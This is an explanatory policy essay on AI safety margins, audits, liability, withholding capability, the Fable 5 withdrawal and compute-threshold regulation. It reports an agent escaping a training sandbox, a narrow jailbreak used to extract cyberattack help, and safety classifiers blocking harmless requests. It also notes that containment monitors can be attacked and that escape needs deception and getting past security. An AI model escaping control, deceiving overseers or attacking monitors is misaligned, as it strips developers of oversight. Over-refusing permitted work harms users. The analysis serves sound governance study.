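Audits could give buyers information they cannot gather themselves. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December they agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

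| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
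| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Buyers can use an auditor's findings only if they see them, and none of these commitments requires a company to publish them.

A developer that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord, though Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter requirements.

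Certification would turn an audit into a label that buyers can read quickly. Chen and colleagues propose that each certificate cover a specific version of a model, along with its instructions, tools and permitted uses. Developers would have to retest the model if any of these changed. At the current pace of releases, testing might have to be quick and largely automated for certificates to stay valid.

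Even incomplete labels can help. In the experiment with ten AI systems, participants who saw each system's accuracy but not its data-quality score chose fewer lemons and earned significantly more than participants without labels, except when lemons were most common. Another group saw both scores and could always identify a good system, which was right 90% of the time. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions to an AI system and earned about 20% less than if they had handed over all of them.

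Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. It also cites research in which security seals made people trust shopping sites more, though more trust helps buyers only if the label is accurate.

### Liability and insurance

Making sellers responsible for results may work better than giving buyers information. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play sellers and customers in a simulated market. Customers needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the sellers knew which. In some groups, a liability rule forced sellers to provide a treatment that solved the customer's problem. In others, customers could verify which treatment they had received, so sellers could not charge for a different one.

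In the experiment, liability made a large difference and verification made little or none, although in theory either rule should have made the market efficient. Letting customers recognize sellers from earlier rounds also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided treatments that did not work. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations in which AI agents played both customers and sellers. With verification alone, no customer ever approached a seller.

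An audit is like verification, because it can show which safeguards a developer has without ensuring they are good enough. These results therefore suggest that audits will be more effective if developers are also liable for harm. But sellers in the experiment could not break the liability rule. In a real case, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the model and win in court, which may take years.

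Liability can give developers a reason to add safeguards even if buyers know nothing about safety. In the illustrative case where nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people, buyers would pay only $1 for the $5 safeguard, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would save $10 a year per user by adding it. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents likewise lead to more spending on safety, but they also reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI.

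However, a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Even under strict liability, a developer therefore has too little financial incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to link liability with certification. In the lighter version, courts would presume a developer was not negligent if it had disclosed how it trained its model and passed approved tests, although a victim could still prove otherwise. In the stronger version, developers of high-impact systems would have to buy insurance. Insurers would probably want to see a certificate before covering a model, which would create steady work for auditors.

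Insurance could also put a price on a risk that buyers cannot see. In the illustrative example, an insurer would expect to pay out $20 a year for each user of the ordinary model and $10 for each user of the safer one. If premiums reflected that difference, the safer model would be $10 a year cheaper to insure per user, and buyers could compare total costs without understanding the safeguards. With several thousand customers on each model, the insurer could use its own claims to check whether the safer one deserved the discount. It would have no claims for a disaster that has never happened, so it would have to rely on audits, but it could afford specialists to judge them.

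## How much capability developers could hold back

An insurer or a court can give a developer a reason to be careful. One way to be careful is to release a model weaker than the best it has, which widens the safety margin. As a formula, the margin is

M = S − C

where S is the highest capability that the developer has shown its safeguards can handle, and C is the capability of the model it has deployed. Better safeguards raise S, once the developer has tested them. Holding capability back lowers C, and its cost depends partly on whether users notice.

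### Why nobody can put a number on the margin

To subtract C from S, a developer needs both in the same unit. METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a general scale for C, but plain hours are misleading. If monitoring works on models with horizons of up to eight hours and the released model has a two-hour horizon, M is six hours. M is also six hours if the monitoring works up to 32 hours and the model is at 26, though that model is much nearer the limit. Counting in doublings works better:

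M = log₂(S / C)

The two-hour model then has a margin of two doublings and the 26-hour model a margin of only 0.3.

Measurement error can be larger than either margin. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings. Developers can be unsure even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

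S is harder to measure than C. Developers test safeguards by trying to break them, and a result such as "nobody found a general way around them in thousands of hours" can't be converted into a time horizon. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging how well their safeguards work. Each danger also needs its own margin, since safeguards may protect well against misuse in biology but poorly against hacking.

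C should also describe the model without its safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with added classifiers that screened each request. If C counted only what the classifiers let through, a stricter classifier would widen the margin both by lowering C and by raising S. But outside testers could measure only the screened version. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic kept all prompts for 30 days.

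### Who would notice a weaker model

Suppose a developer releases the weaker of the two models in the earlier task-mix example. The ordinary user, with 5% hard tasks, loses about 3 percentage points of overall success and would need months to detect it. For a buyer with 60% hard tasks, the loss is

0.4 × (99 − 98) + 0.6 × (60 − 20) = 24.4 points

and about 57 tasks per model would reveal it. A firm that runs hundreds of tasks a day could find out in a morning.

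Heavy users complain when they think a model has got worse. In April 2026, many of them said that Claude had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), though one theory was that they had got used to what once seemed magical. If a developer holds back a new model, its customers keep the one they already have and see no decline, although they can still compare it with what rivals sell.

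### Where the money comes from

A few heavy users can matter more to a developer than millions of light ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of business spenders bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, based on figures from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts those firms' median monthly spending at $7,205 per employee in August. The median firm spent about $12 in July.

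If the top 1% of customers have the 60% mix and everyone else has the 5% mix, the average loss from the weaker model is 3.2 points per customer, but 20 points when customers are weighted by revenue. A developer that counted customers would therefore think the margin had almost no commercial effect, even though most of its enterprise revenue would be at risk. Consumer subscriptions would reduce the revenue-weighted loss, since they come mostly from people with easier tasks.

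Big spenders' tasks may not be mostly hard, though. They also run huge volumes of routine work, and Ramp's data on Fable 5 suggest that they did not need the best model for most of it. Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models in the month after it returned to the market, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The sample leans toward technology firms, so use elsewhere was probably lower. Opus 4.8 alone made up 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to a Ramp breakdown that Willison quotes.

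These shares give a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic would have lost by never releasing Fable. Each Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. If Fable's users had bought the same number of tokens from those models instead, Anthropic's revenue from these firms would have been about 6% lower. If they had moved all their Fable spending to competitors, that revenue would have been 11% lower. The loss could be larger if some customers buy Anthropic's cheaper models because it also sells the best one.

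The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) found that more than two months after Fable's launch, its share was still about 11%. Analysts and investors mainly blamed its price and said that older models could handle most business work. Companies used to choose the most powerful model by default, but according to Ramp, some now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff.

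But businesses did buy a strong model when it cost less. GPT-5.6 Sol, at half Fable's price, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in the quarter to date, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. Reserving a very expensive model for a few specialists may cost a developer little, but holding back a model like Sol would probably cost much more.

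Competition also limits how much capability one developer can hold back alone. By METR's figures, the longest time horizon of any public model has doubled about every four months since March 2025. A developer that stayed two doublings below the frontier would therefore be selling models about eight months behind the best public ones. Ramp describes open-weight models as only a few months behind, so buyers with hard problems could switch to a better open-weight model, usually for less money. One doubling looks more realistic for a developer acting alone, unless most of its customers have easy tasks.

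### Where the research gains come from

Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Holding back a release need not slow this work, because staff can keep using the stronger model. Development would slow if staff couldn't use it either.

In METR's pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 on a small piece of AI research, which gives some idea of how much using the weaker model would slow a developer's research. Suppose a third of a developer's research time with Opus goes to work like this and the rest takes as long with either model. Research that takes 12 months with Fable would then take about 14 with Opus. The one-third is a guess, and the pilot covered a single task, but a developer in a close race would be reluctant to lose two months.

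Users' indifference between models reduces what developers lose by holding back a release, but not what they lose by limiting the models they use themselves.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 customers lost access to the strongest public model but kept all of Anthropic's others, much as they would if a developer chose to hold back its best model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that complying meant abruptly disabling the model for everyone.

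The dispute was about S, though neither side described it that way. Amazon researchers had used Fable to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, and that the government had shown it only a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1 with additional safeguards.

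Few customers seem to have left. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share barely changed, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). But firms that keep paying can still spend less, and Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the withdrawal. Growth then rebounded, with annualized revenue rising from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

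*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) finds that Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers.

The daily figures make it doubtful that customers turned to GLM because they had lost Fable. GLM's traffic was below its usual level for the three days after Fable disappeared, and it jumped only on June 16, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable's price. Part of the drop in Anthropic's share also reflects a high starting point, because Fable's launch had just pushed the share up from 19.1%. Anthropic's traffic fell by only 5% over those two weeks and was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch.

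Users complained mostly about things they could see without comparing capability. Gizmodo reports that early users objected that Fable's safeguards blocked harmless requests, and that some called the model close to unusable. Users of the forum Hacker News were at first angry at the government over the withdrawal. After Fable returned, they were angry at Anthropic because the model refused basic biology questions, passed some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8, and came with usage caps and extra charges. Some users called this a bait and switch.

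A developer that held back voluntarily might fare worse. Customers had used Fable for only three days, so few had built anything on it, and many blamed the government for the loss. The government had also required a restricted preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its wider release in July, so Anthropic's customers had no newly released model from its main American rival to move to. The events of June are better evidence that customers can wait three weeks than that they would accept a permanently weaker model.

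### Trading usefulness for safety

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, describes how developers trade usefulness for safety in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it uses this "safety budget" on whatever reduces risk most for the usefulness lost.

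Suppose a developer will give up at most 5% of its revenue. These options are hypothetical:

| Measure | Cost in revenue | Units of risk removed | Units per 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2% | 10 | 5 |
| Longer testing | 3% | 12 | 4 |
| Holding back the best model, if customers miss it | 6% | 18 | 3 |
| Holding back the best model, if few customers miss it | 3% | 18 | 6 |

If customers would miss the model, the developer releases it and spends the 5% budget on monitoring and testing, which removes 22 units of risk. If few would miss it, holding it back removes the most risk for the money of any option on the list. The developer then holds it back and adds monitoring, and together these remove 28 units for the same 5%. Users' indifference thus lets the same budget remove more risk, as a better safety technique would.

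Redwood describes two situations that the model fits. A developer may care about safety as much as its critics do but feel rushed, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. Or the developer may care less, but make concessions to people it needs, such as employees who threaten to quit. Employees are well placed to bargain because they can work out which measures are worth demanding and check whether the company keeps its word.

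If a developer feels rushed, more capability can lead it to spend more on safety, because a company with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind. This is an argument against holding back research, but Redwood thinks the effect is weak in practice. A lead does not last, because discoveries spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversations and hacking.

The model works badly when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then does whatever most easily satisfies them, which may reduce risk very little. Redwood thinks these cases may matter more. A visible promise to hold back one AI model could win praise while the company neglects a dull but more effective change to its monitoring. In such cases, Redwood recommends asking for specific measures that outsiders can verify, rather than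 a bigger safety budget.

"Usefulness" in the model can also differ from what users need. For example, a user might be fined because the weaker model gave the wrong tax deadline. If nobody traces the error to the weaker model, a developer that counts only lost sales would record no loss.

### Policies that depend on rivals

A developer's margin may also depend on how careful its competitors are. Williams and colleagues examined the safety policies that 13 organizations had published by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they might judge a model's risk relative to what competitors had released. Such a company could weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

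The reasoning is that one company's strict safeguards protect nobody if a terrorist can use another company's model. In its policy, Anthropic said the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would then be small, and promised to press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy had more conditions. The company would have to confirm the rival's lapse, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

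Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know enough to apply these clauses. A company would have to measure how capable a competitor's model is and how strong its safeguards are, when companies struggle to measure this for their own models. The company's reasoning also assumes that terrorists know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both.

The argument is weaker for accidents, because more people using poorly protected models means more accidents. It may be weakest for loss of control. If each such model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of six escapes is 5.9%. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

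Small increases in risk can add up even when each looks reasonable. If six companies in turn each accept 10% more risk than the one before, the last accepts 61% more than the first. A rule like OpenAI's prevents this buildup because it requires a company to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. However, the least careful developer still determines how far the others can lower their protections.

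Anthropic argued along these lines during the Fable dispute, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws and that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That may well have been true of those flaws. But matching the risks of existing models leaves a safe margin only if those models have one.

### Proposals for agreed limits

If fear of falling behind keeps developers from holding back more capability, an agreement could let them all keep wider margins. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

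*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

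OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. The perplexity is 2 if the probability is one-half. Measuring perplexity requires no human graders, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

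However, developers could get around a limit based on perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could keep adding capability that way without reaching the limit. A developer close to the limit could also make its model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its other abilities intact.

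A perfect measure of C would still not measure S. Developers would still have to show that their monitoring works on models up to a given perplexity, and two models with the same score may differ in how well they hide what they are doing. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Anyone setting a legal threshold would have to settle the same questions.

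OpenAI's case for shared rules rests on the claim that caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Constantin's article gives no estimate of the setback, and OpenAI has reason to stress it because it is asking rivals to accept limits. But the claim is plausible, because a pause in training slows research and delays products.

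### Margins that shrink without complaints

If users don't notice when a developer holds capability back, they also won't notice when it stops doing so. Suppose a developer has tested its safeguards only up to an eight-hour horizon, and it replaces a chatbot's two-hour model with a 20-hour one. The safety margin falls from two doublings to minus 1.3. A user who asks for recipes and tidied-up emails would see almost no change, so they couldn't warn anyone that the margin was gone.

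Users may even welcome a smaller margin. If a developer loosens its classifiers, S may fall, but users see fewer refusals. Users' complaints after Fable's return pushed Anthropic in this direction, and it promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Getting better at this would reduce needless refusals without lowering S. But a user whose biology question now gets an answer cannot tell whether Anthropic improved the classifier or only relaxed it.

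Satisfaction ratings and customer losses are therefore poor warning signs. A developer has to track its safety margin by repeating its capability and safeguard tests whenever it changes the model or the safeguards. Outsiders have to rely on audits or on what the developer publishes.

### Models that stay inside the company

Holding back a release mostly protects against misuse by the public. It protects much less against a model acting against its developer's wishes, because that can happen during training or while staff are using the model. The agent that led to OpenAI's September pause escaped during training.

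Internal models therefore need their own safety margin. If a developer has tested its safeguards up to eight hours, sells a two-hour model and uses a 32-hour model internally, the public margin is two doublings and the internal margin is minus two. Some safeguards may work better inside a company, where there are fewer users to watch. But staff may give an internal model access to code, computing power and the company's security systems, and testers sometimes run versions without the usual refusals. A reader commenting on the Redwood post warns that hacking skills make this more dangerous, because many of the monitors meant to contain a model can be attacked.

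Keeping the best model internal is tempting, because the developer gives up some sales but keeps the research gains. It could use those gains to build an even stronger internal model, so the gap between its public and internal models could widen every few months. Customers would have no way to notice, because they would never have used the stronger model.

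## What follows for rules aimed at the most capable models

Regulators can ask about models that customers never see. California, for example, requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. Like the EU, New York and China, the state singles out the most capable models because lawmakers think these pose the greatest dangers. People who can't tell these models from much weaker ones may doubt that they are much more dangerous.

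### How the rules choose models

Most of these rules use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion, and California's is ten times higher. A common rule of thumb for estimating a model's training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

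The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, and the models in the class may change as technology advances and society adapts. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

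California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore legally remain a frontier model long after better ones appear. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators say they want to alert the public to harms from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They concede that those companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that California may then need another law.

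New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Legislators explain in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) that they are concerned advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that align the two laws, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

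US export controls mainly restrict the chips needed to train and run advanced models. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to chips that companies use remotely. BIS (2026) cited national security and said that companies should not be able to get around existing limits by using data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government has also restricted a model directly, by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5.

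China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model uses at least 10^26 training operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

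The commerce ministry's stated aim is to keep AI secure and under human control, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The ministry worries, among other things, that "non-state actors" could obtain technology that generates malicious code and use it against critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with Washington.

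The Chinese draft would not stop foreigners from using even a restricted model through websites, apps or programming interfaces. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that officials distinguish between using a service and receiving the technology behind it. The controls also exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to a notice from the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026). New open-source releases would get nearly automatic licenses. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered theirs within a week.

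A rule meant to prevent misuse could reasonably exempt websites, because the developer can still refuse requests and ban users. It would not make open releases easy, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. These exemptions fit better with keeping control of unpublished Chinese technology than with stopping foreigners from misusing Chinese models.

### Which harms need a frontier model

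Whether the most capable models deserve special rules depends on the harm. A simple way to estimate the expected harm from a kind of misuse is

harm = n × p × L

where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the damage from a success. A more capable model mainly raises p. Cheaper and more widely available models mainly raise n.

Serious biological or cyber misuse requires success at a series of hard tasks. Suppose an attempt has ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the whole series 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it 35% of the time. The stronger model is only one and a half times as reliable on each step but almost 60 times as likely to succeed overall, a difference that someone using both models for recipes would not see.

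The example doesn't account for people retrying a failed step, which narrows the gap between the weaker and stronger models. It also leaves out that some steps need physical skill a chatbot can't supply, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests.

Fraud often needs only a fluent, believable message, which much weaker models can write. If a stronger model raised the share of scam messages that work from 1% to 1.1%, losses would rise by 10%. If a cheaper model led scammers to send three times as many messages, losses would triple.

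| Harm | What the model has to do | What increases the harm most |
|---|---|---|
| Serious biological misuse | Give reliable expert help with many hard steps | Greater capability |
| Major cyberattacks | Find and exploit weaknesses that experts missed | Greater capability |
| Escape from human control | Plan, deceive and get past security | Greater capability, including in unreleased models |
| Ordinary scams | Write convincingly | More scammers with cheap models |
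| Political persuasion | Write or talk convincingly | More people reached, and training for persuasion |
| Emotional dependence | Be pleasant and always available | More users, and design choices such as personality |

The same type of harm can require little capability or a lot, depending on how it is carried out. Writing a scam email is easy, but an agent needs much more capability to find victims, talk to them for weeks and move the money without human help. Hacking can also be easy when criminals use known tools against badly protected systems.

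California's law mostly covers harms that need a very capable model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

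If scammers used a chatbot to take $1,000 each from a million people, the $1 billion total would probably not count, because the losses would come from many separate incidents and people would be running the scams. A single billion-dollar theft by an unsupervised agent could count, since the definition includes theft by deception. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would almost never qualify.

### Persuasion across model sizes

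In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues directly tested how much persuasion depends on capability. They had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then ran a randomized survey experiment with 25,982 people to measure how far the messages changed readers' views.

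The frontier models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size had no significant effect. The best models already did both almost perfectly, so still larger models had little room to improve.

A single message is a limited test, because a capable model might do better in a conversation, where it can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested conversations in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.6 points more persuasive on a 100-point opinion scale.

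How developers trained and instructed a model often affected its persuasiveness more than compute did. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the trend would give for a hundredfold increase in compute. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. With such training, the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

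A compute threshold would not cover that small model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the rule of thumb. That is around a fourteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. A little extra training for persuasion would barely change the total.

Capability still affects persuasion in these results. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with a thousand times as much would be almost five points more persuasive, which could matter in a close election if enough people talked to it. The participants were paid and had short conversations with models that are now old, so nobody can tell from these experiments what a much more capable model could do over months of daily contact.

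There is less evidence on how fraud and emotional dependence vary with model size. Users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and many wanted the weaker model back for its warmth. This suggests that attachment doesn't depend on having the strongest model.

### How long the frontier stays ahead

A rule for frontier models controls a dangerous capability only until models the rule doesn't cover have it too. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Ramp's more recent description is consistent with both.

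The lag probably varies by task, and public tests may make it look shorter than it is, because developers can train their models to do well on them. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. With time horizons doubling about every four months and the leader's at 27 hours, a model three months behind would have a horizon of about 16 hours (60% of the leader's), and one eight months behind would have about 7 hours (a quarter).

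A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As developers spend more on training, models well behind the frontier cross the threshold. Better training methods also let other developers match earlier frontier models with less compute, so their models can have the same dangerous capabilities and stay below the threshold.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. If a capability now takes C operations, the time until it takes less than a threshold T is then

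months = 8 × log₂(C / T)

A capability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would fall below California's threshold in 16 months and below the EU's in about three and a half years. These estimates are rough because the halving time is uncertain and was estimated from models trained before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers. California's definition counts the compute used for a model's original training and later changes, but doesn't explicitly include compute spent on a separate model that produced the training data.

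A parameter threshold like China's has a different weakness because it counts all of a model's parameters, and many large models use only a small part of them for each token. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. China's draft would restrict this model, while the EU would not presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

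China's top-ten test avoids the problem of a fixed number, but it needs a ranking. Arena's general scores would be a poor basis for one, because they partly reflect style and the top models' scores are almost equal. More seriously, a relative test can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose the tenth-best model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and a competitor then releases a better model. The first model drops to eleventh and no longer meets the test, although it is just as dangerous as before.

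California may soon face the same choice. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on a few leading companies. But once the frontier has passed the point where models become dangerous, a threshold that rises with it will leave out some dangerous models. Legislators anticipated this problem when they conceded that models behind the frontier might one day need their own law.

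### Rules for models, uses and companies

The best argument for focusing on frontier models is that dangerous capabilities usually appear there first, at a few companies that can afford to test carefully. Regulators can learn from these models what open-weight models may be able to do within a year. Software companies can use that time to fix weaknesses before cheap models can find them.

Rules aimed at the most capable models also do little harm to users who can't tell those models from weaker ones. Most people would lose almost nothing if safety tests delayed a frontier model by two months, though developers and businesses with hard problems would lose more.

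Critics say a few months' delay achieves little if a similar model then becomes available to everyone, possibly from a developer the rule doesn't reach, but the delay also gives regulators time to decide how to handle the open-weight models. The more serious criticism is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

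*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to decide which models to test more closely, then base any safeguards on the results. This is close to the EU's approach, where the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it isn't dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for designation go beyond capability and include how many users a model has.

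Supporters of use-based rules think regulators should look at what people do with a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to determine whether the sender is marketing a product or committing fraud. Email filters and banks have more of that context and are often better placed to stop the fraud. Such rules suit harms that weak models can cause. For example, California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, whatever the size of the model.

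Rules about use are much less effective against someone who already intends to break the law. Making it illegal to build a biological weapon with AI adds little to existing bans, and the damage may be done before anyone discovers the offense. Rules about use also don't cover a model that escapes during training, when it has no customers.

Rules can instead apply to a whole company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing companies by features such as their spending on AI research and development. A regulator could then examine how a company secures and uses all its models, including internal ones, without deciding whether each new version crosses a threshold. This approach would be well suited to regulating developers whose best models never reach the public.

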